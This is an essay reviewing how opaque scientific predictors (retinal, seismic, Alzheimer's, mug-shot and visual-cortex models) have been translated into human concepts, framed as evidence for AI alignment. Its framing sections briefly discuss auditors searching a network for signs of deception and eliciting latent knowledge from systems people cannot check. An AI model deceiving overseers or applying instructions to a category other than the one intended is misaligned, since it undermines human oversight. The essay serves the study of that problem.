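# What Unexplained Scientific Predictors Suggest About Translating Superhuman AI Concepts

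## Opaque scientific predictors and the question put to their record

An opaque predictor is a model that predicts accurately on some test, but whose users cannot state the basis for its predictions. One such model predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors have examined retinas since the mid-nineteenth century, but they knew of no feature in these photographs that distinguishes men from women. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a neural network that reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the task. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier network by Poplin and colleagues, trained on about ten times as many photographs, had reached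 0.97.

The network also kept this ability in an external test, which used data from a source not used in training. It was right on 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the camera was different and many of the eyes were diseased.

Researchers in fields from medical imaging to protein biology have since tried to put into words what networks like this one respond to. Their attempts bear on whether people will be able to understand the concepts used by AI systems more capable than they are. This is a question in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend.

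### Features, concepts and translations

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. It may be as simple as the redness of one patch of a photograph, or it may be a weighted sum over thousands of pixels that matches nothing ophthalmologists have named. A concept is a stable category that a person can recognise in new cases, combine with other categories and use for more than one purpose. "Blood vessel" is a concept because an eye doctor can point out the vessels in a new photograph, describe them as narrow or twisted, and use them to judge both diabetes and blood pressure.

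Translation turns a model's feature into a statement that people can understand and test without the model. For example, anyone with photographs and a rule for counting branches can check the statement "Male eyes have more vessel branches." A printout of the network's arithmetic is exact, but it is not a translation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers already have a network's full computation and do not regard that as understanding it. They also criticize very broad remarks, such as that the chess program AlphaZero does not mind giving up material for position, which may be true but give people little help in controlling the program or deciding when to trust it.

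### Why alignment needs translation

People state their values, instructions and safety checks in human concepts. An operator who tells a system not to mislead customers needs the system to have a concept that corresponds to misleading. An auditor who searches a network for signs of deception needs to be able to recognise them. A system that outperforms people may do so partly because it divides up the world differently. The system could then apply the operator's instruction to a similar but different category, and the auditor could be relying on a signal whose meaning she has only guessed. Legibility is the extent to which people can translate a system's concepts into their own with the resources they have.

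Hewitt and colleagues picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example from the machine's side is move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, AlphaGo won the game, and nobody has yet stated the general pattern, if there was one, behind it. The overlap can also mislead people. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They called it a "sentiment neuron", a familiar label that can lead people to assume the machine's category has the same boundaries as theirs. Hewitt and colleagues take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise and do not measure it. Scientific predictors are one of the few ways to see how large it is in practice.

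Theorists of oversight face the same gap. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the problem formally, assuming that the developers and the system share one set of variables. Without that assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer, because the question may concern something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out the favourable case, in which a linear map carries the system's features into the human's and the human has access to that map. The ambiguity in the human's feedback then disappears. Whether any such map exists for a system beyond human ability is an empirical question.

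*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a more everyday version of this problem "vocabulary mismatch". The user supplies a list of concepts, the developers train a classifier for each, and the system builds its explanation from those concepts. The method also identifies cases where the user's list is too short to explain what the system did, but it doesn't show whether a longer list would help.

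### How a translation proceeds

A translation starts from a predictor that has passed a test. Some method identifies a candidate feature, a person describes it in words, and researchers test that description without the model. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) completed all these steps on a small scale for the prediction of sex from retinal images, keeping the data for each stage separate.

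The researchers trained their network on 3,306 photographs; Poplin and colleagues had used roughly 540 times as many. The network reached an AUROC of 0.66 on unseen photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on unseen photographs from a Vancouver hospital, while a copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Both collections had also supplied training photographs, so neither test was external. The researchers had excluded eyes with signs of disease, because a disease more common in one sex could have given the network a cue unrelated to the anatomy of healthy eyes.

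To find candidates, the researchers looked at heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. They also altered photographs to make the network's "male" output as strong as possible. Thick tubes resembling vessels appeared in the altered photographs, and the optic disc gained a sharper edge.

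From these pictures, Delavari and colleagues wrote down 14 hypotheses, each with a direction and a way to measure it, such as that males have a larger optic disc, a darker ring around it, and more branches in their vessels. They concede that this stage is subjective. Earlier studies had singled out the macula, the central region of the retina, but Delavari and colleagues did not identify it as a separate theme, and their hypotheses touch on it only through its blood vessels. One safeguard against subjectivity is to have people describe the images separately. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, two teams of retinal specialists independently described what the eye scans in each computer-made group had in common.

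Delavari and colleagues then measured all 14 differences on 100 new photographs and tested nine of them on a further 400. Five of the nine held up after a correction for multiple comparisons. Male eyes had greater total vessel length, more branching points, more branches, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina and a darker ring around the disc. The effects were much smaller in the larger set. The difference in number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27, and the difference in disc area fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and did not hold up.

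The last part of the study tested whether people could learn to pick the male eye out of a pair. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right 65.9 percent of the time. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal images did just as well, improving from 52.0 to 66.2 percent. AUROC measures accuracy on this same task, so both groups roughly matched the small network they were learning from, but not the networks that scored 0.93 and 0.97.

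The training combined verbal descriptions with 50 practice pairs and feedback, and no group had the practice alone, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The measurements show that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but not that the network relied on those differences. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to sexing day-old chicks, a skill that took professionals years to acquire. The distinguishing feature there was also hard to find but easy to learn. After Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple one and explained it to novices, the novices soon performed about as well as the professionals.

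### Methods for proposing a feature

Attribution maps, which include heat maps and saliency maps, score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. They don't show which features of that part mattered. For example, a map can highlight a blood vessel without showing whether its width, colour or course was important. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a review of retinal models, warns that the maps may change when the image is altered slightly, and that several studies never checked the highlighted regions against real lesions.

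Another approach is to synthesise the input that most activates a unit. An optimiser starts from noise or a real photograph and gradually changes the pixels to raise the activity of one unit or output. The resulting image exaggerates what the unit responds to. It takes a lot of tuning to make such images recognisable, and even then two people may interpret the same one differently.

Researchers can generate before-and-after images that change one property, keep the rest of the image as constant as the generator allows, and measure how much the prediction changes. In *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026), making the vessels more twisted raised the predicted probability of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from below 0.17 to above 0.93. The paper shows this in three examples and with two network designs.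 Unlike the measurements on male and female eyes, this intervention provides evidence that the classifier responds to the named property. But this version of the method requires someone to think of the property first.

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such guess, is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that in models of protein sequences, this technique has recovered features that biologists can interpret as binding sites and structural motifs.

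Distillation replaces the opaque model with one simple enough to read, often a formula. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe symbolic regression, in which a program searches for equations that are both short and accurate. It either builds expressions from elementary operations or selects the fewest terms it needs from a prepared library. A formula is already a statement, so it needs little translation into words, but any of the opaque model's accuracy that it fails to reproduce remains unexplained.

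Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of an accurate model yields only hypotheses about the phenomenon. Researchers therefore still have to test the statement against the phenomenon itself, whichever method proposes the feature.

### Four outcomes and what each would suggest

Some features turn out to be familiar compositions, meaning an existing concept, or a short combination of existing concepts, used in a new role. The five retinal differences are of this kind. Vessel length and branch counts were available measurements, but nobody had used them to tell a man's eye from a woman's. If most features were like this, human vocabulary could probably describe many of a superhuman AI's concepts, and the main work would be finding the right combinations. Hewitt and colleagues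 discuss this position and object that a description can be correct but too cumbersome to use, much as people would struggle to talk about houses without the word "house".

A new concept is a feature that people can learn and apply but can't express briefly with existing concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect many of these and propose coining words for them. If the record of opaque scientific predictors were full of new concepts, people willing to study could hope to follow systems more capable than themselves, and the effort required to teach them would set the limit.

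An artifact predicts an outcome because of how someone collected or processed the data rather than because of the phenomenon under study, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. For example, if one clinic photographed mostly women and used its own type of camera, a network could predict sex well by recognising the camera. If artifacts usually explained the accuracy of opaque models, that accuracy would be poor evidence that machines have concepts people lack, and the urgent task would be to catch shortcuts before anyone depended on them.

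The unexplained remainder is the predictive power that no proposed translation accounts for. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) predicted sex from 42 named measurements of the retina, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. They report 80.4 percent accuracy, against 97 percent for the best network, and write that the features behind the network's prediction remain elusive. The network's figure is actually an AUROC. Theirs probably is too, since *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an earlier score from the same method as an AUROC. Even so, the gap only loosely measures what remains unnamed. The named measurements came from 1,653 eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima, while the network trained on nearly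 1.8 million photographs from elsewhere, so some of the gap may reflect less data and a simpler model. If large remainders were common and did not shrink with effort, people would have to oversee superhuman systems without knowing everything those systems respond to, and would have to rely on tests of behaviour and limits on what the systems may do.

A single predictor can have a few features that are combinations of familiar concepts, one that is a shortcut, and others that are neither, so a tally of the record has to count features rather than models.

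People who draw lessons from that record disagree on three points. The first is what counts as a new concept, since existing words can describe almost any feature if the description is long enough. The second is how much selective reporting distorts the record, since successful translations are easier to publish than failed ones. The third is whether narrow predictors, such as a network whose only input is retinal images, belong in the reference class for superhuman AI, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one.

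## The view that the features are familiar concepts in new roles

On one reading of the record, most of the features are combinations of familiar concepts, so people already have most of the vocabulary they need to describe them. One reason to expect this is that people choose a model's inputs and labels using the concepts they have, so many of the features it computes should be close to those concepts. Ratti goes further, arguing that machine learning cannot change the background concepts of biology at all, but Champion disputes this in *Strong Novelty Regained*.

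The best evidence for this view comes from research on earthquakes, Alzheimer's disease and judges' decisions. The earthquake researchers ended up with a quantity from engineering, the Alzheimer's researchers with a measurement from cancer research, and the researchers studying judges with an everyday remark about how someone looks.

### Stress and distance in earthquake aftershocks

A large earthquake, or mainshock, changes the stress in the rock around it, and smaller aftershocks follow. Seismologists have long-standing laws for how many aftershocks to expect and how quickly they die away, but where aftershocks will strike is harder to forecast. One standard physical measure is the Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates how far the mainshock has pushed nearby faults towards slipping.

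In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a neural network in *Nature* that did much better than this measure. They divided the surroundings of 199 mainshocks into geographic cells and trained the network to estimate the probability that a cell contained at least one aftershock. The 12 inputs for each cell were the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change, and the same six values with a minus sign, which added no information. The network had six layers of 50 units. On 57 mainshocks kept for testing, it reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress.

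DeVries and colleagues also found that three single quantities accounted for most of the network's result: the sum of the absolute stress components, the maximum shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion, a formula that predicts when a material will give way under load. ZME Science described the formula as a tool from metallurgy that now had a use in earthquake science, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reported the researchers' claim that neither it nor the maximum shear stress had been widely used to forecast earthquakes. According to *Forecasting earthquake aftershock locations with AI-assisted science* (DeVries, 2018), an unintended consequence of the research was that the network helped the team identify physical quantities that may be important in how earthquakes arise.

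Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, dispute that the network contributed anything. They point out that the same team had already ranked the same stress measures in 2017 and obtained an AUROC of about 0.85 from them. They then replaced the network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit of a neural network. It did as well as the full network on the same test data when given only one of the stress measures, and slightly better when given the distance from the earthquake's rupture and the average slip (how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other).

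| Model | Inputs for each cell | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network of DeVries and colleagues | 12 values from the stress change | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on stress | One stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | Distance to the rupture, average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model fits on one line, with the distance *r* and the slip *d* both in metres:

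P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

These coefficients imply that the odds of a cell containing an aftershock are almost exactly inversely proportional to distance, so a cell twice as far away has half the odds. The odds also rise with the square root of the slip. Mignan (2019) explains in *Forecasting aftershocks* that seismologists already accepted that the density of aftershocks falls off as a power of the distance from the mainshock. He suspects that Coulomb stress scored badly because of an assumption about how much of the region's existing stress the mainshock released, and speculates that it too would reach about 0.85 under the opposite assumption.

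Meade, senior author on the 2018 paper, replied that close approximation by a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", as quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). Both sides therefore accept that a short expression in existing terms scores about as well as the network. They disagree about who deserves the credit. The 2017 ranking favours Mignan and Broccardo, because the stress measures were familiar and Meade's team had given them their new role a year before the network appeared.

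Shah (2019), a data scientist, also questioned the test itself. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, he suspected data leakage because the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data, when the reverse is normal. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains leakage as evaluating a model on the same data it trained on, or on similar data, which makes its accuracy look better than it is. In his code repository, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, Shah obtained similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million and pointed to a possible leak in how the training and test data were separated. *Nature* declined to act, and DeVries and Meade replied that the concerns had no scientific foundation.

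A higher test score is odd, but it doesn't prove a leak, since the 57 test mainshocks may have been easier to predict. The regression, with only two parameters, cannot memorise particular earthquakes, and it reached the same score on the same test set, so memorised answers probably don't explain the 0.85.

The larger weakness of the case, as evidence about what networks learn, is that this network received so little information. Mignan notes that it never received a map of the stress around an earthquake. It treated each cell as a separate example described by 12 numbers, which seismologists had already computed from their own theory. The network therefore had little opportunity to form an unfamiliar feature. Later work in the same field has also favoured simple models. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a network that forecast weekly earthquake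 counts lost its advantage over a linear model once that model had a separate constant for each cell of the map.

### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, works on much rawer data. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on DNA sequences and their methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. Some of the DNA was cell-free, meaning short fragments that circulate in the blood. Prima Mente added a classifier that uses Pleiades's internal activity to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The company trained the classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's.

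This account comes from the companies themselves. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it worked out what the classifier relied on. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

The researchers began with probes, which are small models trained to predict one chosen property from a larger model's internal activity. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less accurate about where in the genome the fragment came from. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the classifier may not use it. The presence of length information is also unsurprising, since Pleiades reads fragments letter by letter and longer fragments give it more letters to read.

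To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades. They applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would change the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's disease.

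The researchers next tried to predict the disease from fragment length without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments in a given size range, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 candidates that it picked at least 90 times. The finished translation was a logistic regression on those 11 measures. Roughly, it means that in certain regions of the genome, the mix of fragment lengths differs between people with and without the disease.

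The external test used 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. The length model reached an AUROC of 0.78 (95 percent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A model built the same way from methylation reached 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79), and one based on the cell types the fragments came from reached 0.54. Combining all three kinds of measure gave 0.84. The final classifier was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it was not responding to brain disease in general.

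The test included too few people to establish much. The lower end of the interval for length is not far above chance, and the intervals for length and methylation overlap, so the test does not firmly show even that length is the better predictor. Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

Goodfire also leaves open whether fragment length reflects the disease or a confounder, such as a difference in how the samples were collected. As a precaution, the researchers replaced each person's raw values with rankings across the 354 regions. If careless storage shortened all of someone's fragments equally, the rankings would stay the same. But a disturbance that affected some regions more than others could still change them. If that produced the result, the feature would be an artifact, even though length is a familiar concept.

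"Length" may also be too coarse a description. The nine features responded to length with differing specificity, and Goodfire suspects that Pleiades encodes it in a more complicated way than a simple count. When the researchers plotted the model's internal activity for fragments of different lengths, the points formed a U-shaped curve with distinctive bends near 147 and 167 letters. In the cell, 147 letters of DNA wrap around the protein spool that packs it, and 167 letters include the stretch that links one spool to the next. This favours the familiar-concept view, because even the details of the encoding corresponded to something biologists could name.

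### Grooming in judges' decisions

The third translation needed no technical vocabulary. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. They do not claim that a face predicts what a defendant will do.

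The network's AUROC was only 0.625, but judges are inconsistent and hard to predict from any information. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in their decisions. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the network's ranking, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

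Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked whether the network had merely rediscovered what people already knew. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits from the psychology of faces (dominance, trustworthiness, competence and attractiveness) together explained 22.3 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. They also paid people to guess which defendants a judge would detain. The guesses were modestly accurate, but the network still predicted well after the researchers controlled for them, so it was also using something that people were not using, even unconsciously.

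Any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the judge. To isolate what affected the prediction, the researchers used a generative network, a model that produces realistic images, to alter a mug shot step by step until the predicted chance of detention had risen or fallen as much as possible. This produced pairs of artificial faces that differed only in what affected the prediction.

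Ludwig and Mullainathan asked online workers to interpret the pairs instead of doing it themselves, because they worried that a researcher could see almost anything in them, as in an ink blot. The workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, learned whether they were right and earned money for correct guesses. They started only a little above chance but soon reached nearly 70 percent accuracy. Afterwards they described in their own words how the faces differed. According to Bocconi University, more than 30 percent gave some version of "well groomed". A separate group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

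The researchers repeated the procedure with new pairs that did not differ in grooming. This time the workers consistently named a "heavy" face, meaning a wider, rounder or puffier one. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the quarter with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than the quarter with the least heavy faces. In a later experiment, people playing the judge were also more likely to detain a defendant whose photograph the researchers had altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced.

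Together the two features explained far more of the network's predictions than the other variables, including race and skin colour, except for gender. Grooming alone explained only a fraction, which Ludwig and Mullainathan take as a sign that many more factors have yet to be named. People already know what a well-groomed person looks like, but the pattern was new even to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

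The method is biased towards finding familiar concepts, as its inventors acknowledge. A feature counts as found only when several strangers independently put it into words, so the procedure cannot produce a wholly new concept. If the network also responded to something for which there is no word, the workers might have learned to spot it, and it might have contributed to their 70 percent, but it would not have appeared among their answers. The other two cases have a milder form of the same bias. Mignan and Broccardo tried only quantities that seismologists could already name, and Goodfire probed only for properties that someone had thought to list. The familiar answers therefore show that familiar concepts explain a good deal, but they are weaker evidence about whether anything unfamiliar remains.

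### Whether a simple substitute is a translation

Critics of the view can accept all three results and still object to what people infer from them, because a simple model may match the network's score without computing what the network computes. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 wrongly orders 15 percent of the pairs of one cell with an aftershock and one without. Two such models could be wrong about entirely different pairs, and would then disagree on 30 percent of all such pairs.

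The aftershock case shows that this is a practical problem. Several stress measures score 0.85 on their own, and distance combined with slip scores 0.86. These are different quantities, so we can't tell from the scores alone which of them, if any, the network tracks. It never received distance or slip as inputs, although the stress change depends on both. Mignan and Broccardo wanted to forecast aftershocks, so they reasonably fitted their regressions to the aftershocks and not to the network's output. Goodfire likewise selected its 11 measures for how well they separated patients from controls. A substitute made this way is a rival theory of the phenomenon, and people could learn little about the model from it even if the theory is very good.

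Equal scores prove nothing about the computation, so the best reply relies on other evidence. Researchers can compare the predictions case by case. Ludwig and Mullainathan measured how much of the variation in their network's predictions each named feature explained, and DeVries and colleagues related their stress measures to their network's own result. Researchers can also look inside the model. Goodfire's claim about Pleiades does not depend on the 0.78, because the attribution step had already traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features that follow fragment length. A third method is to change the named property and see whether the output changes, as in the work on twisted retinal vessels. For models of the brain, researchers can check a plain-language description of a neuron against its responses to new images.

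Defenders of the view can also argue from simplicity, as Mignan does by appealing to Occam's razor. If three coefficients forecast aftershocks as well as the network's 13,451 parameters do, the network's accuracy is no reason to think it contains a further concept of how earthquakes work. This argument is convincing as an answer to the scientific question, at least until someone finds earthquakes on which the network does better.

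A substitute for the network is less help to an auditor, who has to know what that particular network will do with an unusual input. The two may diverge on unusual inputs even if they agree on ordinary ones, so she would need to compare them on inputs chosen to make them disagree. The morphed mug shots come closest to such a test, because they change a face in the direction that most changes the network's output. People could still name part of what had changed.

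## Models of visual cortex that reveal what neurons respond to

Neuroscientists can test a translated feature more directly than seismologists can. A neuron in the visual cortex becomes active when the animal sees certain patterns. Researchers can train a network to predict that activity, use the network to find the pattern that should excite the neuron most, and then show the animal that pattern while recording from the same neuron. The research on judges had a similar but less direct check, because it tested people playing the judge rather than the judges whose decisions the network had learned to predict.

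Neuroscientists call such a network a digital twin. It predicts how each recorded neuron will respond to any image, including images the animal has never seen. To translate the image that excites a neuron most into a verbal description, someone still has to say which of the image's properties matter. Researchers have tested the images on living animals, but their tests of verbal descriptions are more recent and less direct.

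### The loop from recording to verification

In 2019 Andreas Tolias's group, then at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, completed the whole loop with five mice. On the first day each mouse saw 5,000 photographs for half a second each, and another 100 photographs ten times each. As the mouse watched, a microscope recorded a fluorescent signal of activity from more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex.

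Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's response from the pixels of the photograph. Three layers shared by all the neurons computed features of the image, and a separate readout for each neuron combined those features at one location. The network also accounted for where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running, which all affect the recorded activity. Neurons respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. On the 100 repeated photographs, the network achieved about 78 percent of the accuracy that this variability allowed.

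The next step was to find the image *I*\* with the highest predicted response:

*I*\* = argmax *f*(*I*)

Here *f*(*I*) is the predicted response of one neuron to image *I*, averaged over four separately trained copies of the network. The program could not try every possible image, so it started from random noise and repeated this step:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = blurₜ( *I*ₜ + η · smooth[∇*f*(*I*ₜ)] )

The gradient ∇*f*(*I*ₜ) indicates how much a slight change to each pixel would raise the predicted response, and η sets the step size. The researchers smoothed the gradient and blurred the image, less and less as the search went on, which removed speckle that would have hidden the pattern. They then gave all the finished images the same average brightness and contrast, so that no image could draw the strongest response simply by being more intense.

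Over the following days they located the same neurons again and showed each mouse the images made for 150 of them. The network's predictions held fairly well for these synthetic images, even though it had trained only on photographs. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.68.

### Departures from the textbook edge filter

According to textbooks, a V1 neuron responds best to an edge or a set of stripes at a particular angle and place. The usual mathematical description is a Gabor function, which represents stripes that fade out with distance from a centre:

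*G*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−[(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)²] / 2σ²) · cos(2π(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ)/λ + φ)

Six numbers specify the pattern: the two coordinates of its centre (*a* and *b*), its size σ, the angle θ, the stripe spacing λ, and the phase φ, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall.

Many of the images from the mouse experiment looked quite different, with sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots and curved strokes. In one mouse, the researchers also found the best possible Gabor pattern for each of the 150 neurons and showed both images to the animal. The synthesised image produced the stronger response in 131 neurons, and the difference was statistically significant in 93 of them. Only two neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor pattern. The synthesised image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same region,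 in 114 neurons, though the difference was significant in only 52.

These counts overstate how often mouse neurons differ from the textbook description. From the neurons that were reasonably predictable, the researchers chose those for which the network most outperformed a simpler model based on a linear filter, so neurons that behaved like edge filters were the least likely to be chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the textbook description fails for many neurons in mouse V1, but it doesn't measure what share of them.

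The experiment tested how these neurons respond to images, not whether the words "corner" and "checkerboard" describe what they respond to. A neuron whose best image contains a corner may be responding to the curve beside it, or to a combination that "corner" only roughly describes. The neurons therefore don't clearly add support for the view that features are familiar concepts, even though their labels are familiar words.

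### Controlling macaque neurons without describing them

In the same year, *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) applied image synthesis to area V4 in macaque monkeys. V4 is further along the visual pathway, and its neurons respond to curves, textures, colours and combinations of these. No equation describes V4 neurons as compactly as the Gabor function describes edge filters.

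Bashivan and colleagues tried to push the activity of a single recording site beyond the highest level that natural images produced. They also tried to control a group of 5 to 40 sites at once, making one site highly active while the others stayed quiet. Their images predictably pushed the chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They controlled whole groups imperfectly, but describe the degree of independent control as unprecedented.

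None of this required a description of what the sites responded to. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes one of the researchers as saying, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". The result is good evidence that the model's features match those of the neurons, at least near the top of the neurons' range. It also shows that researchers can accurately predict and even control neural activity well before anyone has a translation.

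### A receptive field in two parts

A single best image doesn't show which of its details a neuron needs. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesised 20 images for each neuron. They made the images as different from one another as possible, pixel by pixel, while requiring each to have a predicted response of at least 85 percent of the best image's. The neuron needs the features that stay the same across all 20 images and tolerates changes in the rest, so the set begins to describe a category rather than a single example.

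The researchers first tried the method on simulated simple and complex cells, the two kinds of neuron described in textbooks. A simple cell responds to stripes only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. The method recovered both behaviours. They then applied it to twins of neurons from 14 mice. Some neurons resembled simple cells and a small number resembled complex cells, but many followed neither pattern.

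In these neurons, the receptive field (the part of the visual scene that affects the neuron) had two regions side by side. One required a particular pattern in a particular position, while the other required a certain texture that could be shifted, so almost any piece cut from a larger sheet of that texture would work. In about 77 percent of neurons, the texture region contained finer detail than the pattern region.

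Ding and colleagues showed the varied images to eight mice and recorded from 500 of the target neurons. On average, the images produced 75 percent of the response to the best image, compared with the 85 percent the twin had predicted. Other images that were closer to the best image in pixels, but altered in random directions, produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied images, so pixel similarity to the best image was not enough to produce a strong response. Because mice have poor eyesight, the researchers also checked that the mice could see the differences between the varied images. A classifier using the activity of the surrounding neurons could tell two of the images apart 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

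The researchers then used their description to make new images. They copied the fixed region from the neuron's best image and filled the other region with random pieces of a texture made for that neuron. These images produced 86 percent of the response to the freely synthesised ones. When the researchers filled the whole receptive field with pieces of texture, which would suit a neuron that tolerated shifts everywhere, the response fell to 31 percent. Blanking the fixed region of the best image reduced the response to 74 percent, and blanking the texture region reduced it to 33 percent, so both regions mattered. Most of the tested neurons had shown unusually high tolerance for variation, but the researchers report that the findings also held in a random sample of well-predicted neurons.

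This comes closer to a full test of a translation than the 2019 experiments did, because people stated a rule, made new images from it and found that living neurons responded to them. The proposed function of the two regions has weaker support. Ding and colleagues suggest that the neurons help to detect the boundaries of objects, because an object and its background often differ in how fine their texture is. To test this, the researchers made images with stripes of different spacing and angle inside and outside the outlines of birds. In the twin, 99.1 percent of the V1 neurons responded most to an image with a boundary, while most simulated simple and complex cells responded most to unbroken stripes. This comparison did not include responses recorded from mice.

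The two-part field may be a new concept. Ding and colleagues call it a new form of invariance, and they present evidence that it isn't a blend of simple and complex cells or a product of the known interaction between a receptive field's centre and its surround. It also works like a concept in some ways, because researchers can use it to identify two-part neurons in new animals, measure how strongly the pattern applies to each one and look for it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues note a close parallel with units in artificial networks that detect coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other, but this resemblance doesn't settle whether the concept is new.

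However, neuroscientists already used every term in the description: textures, fineness of detail, tolerance to shifts and regions of a receptive field. One sentence in those terms is enough to convey the rule. So unless we adopt a stricter test of novelty, the two-part field is a combination of familiar concepts that deserves its own name.

The sentence describes the form that the neurons share, but it leaves out each neuron's own texture and fixed pattern, which the twin supplies only as pictures. These details matter, because the response fell to 74 percent when the researchers put other neurons' textures into the texture region.

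### Features that suppress a neuron

A description can also be incomplete because it covers only what excites a neuron. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied neurons that are fairly active even when the animal looks at a grey screen, so their activity can go down as well as up. The researchers recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, in two macaques for each area, and used digital twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

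The photographs that most suppressed a neuron had as much in common with one another as the ones that most excited it did. In V1, the exciting images contained edges and stripes, as expected from textbook accounts of monkey V1. The suppressing images differed from them in several ways, including the angle, spacing and phase of the stripes and the texture. Between the two extremes, activity varied roughly in proportion to how closely an image resembled one or the other. A full account of such a neuron therefore has to include both the feature that excites it and the feature that suppresses it.

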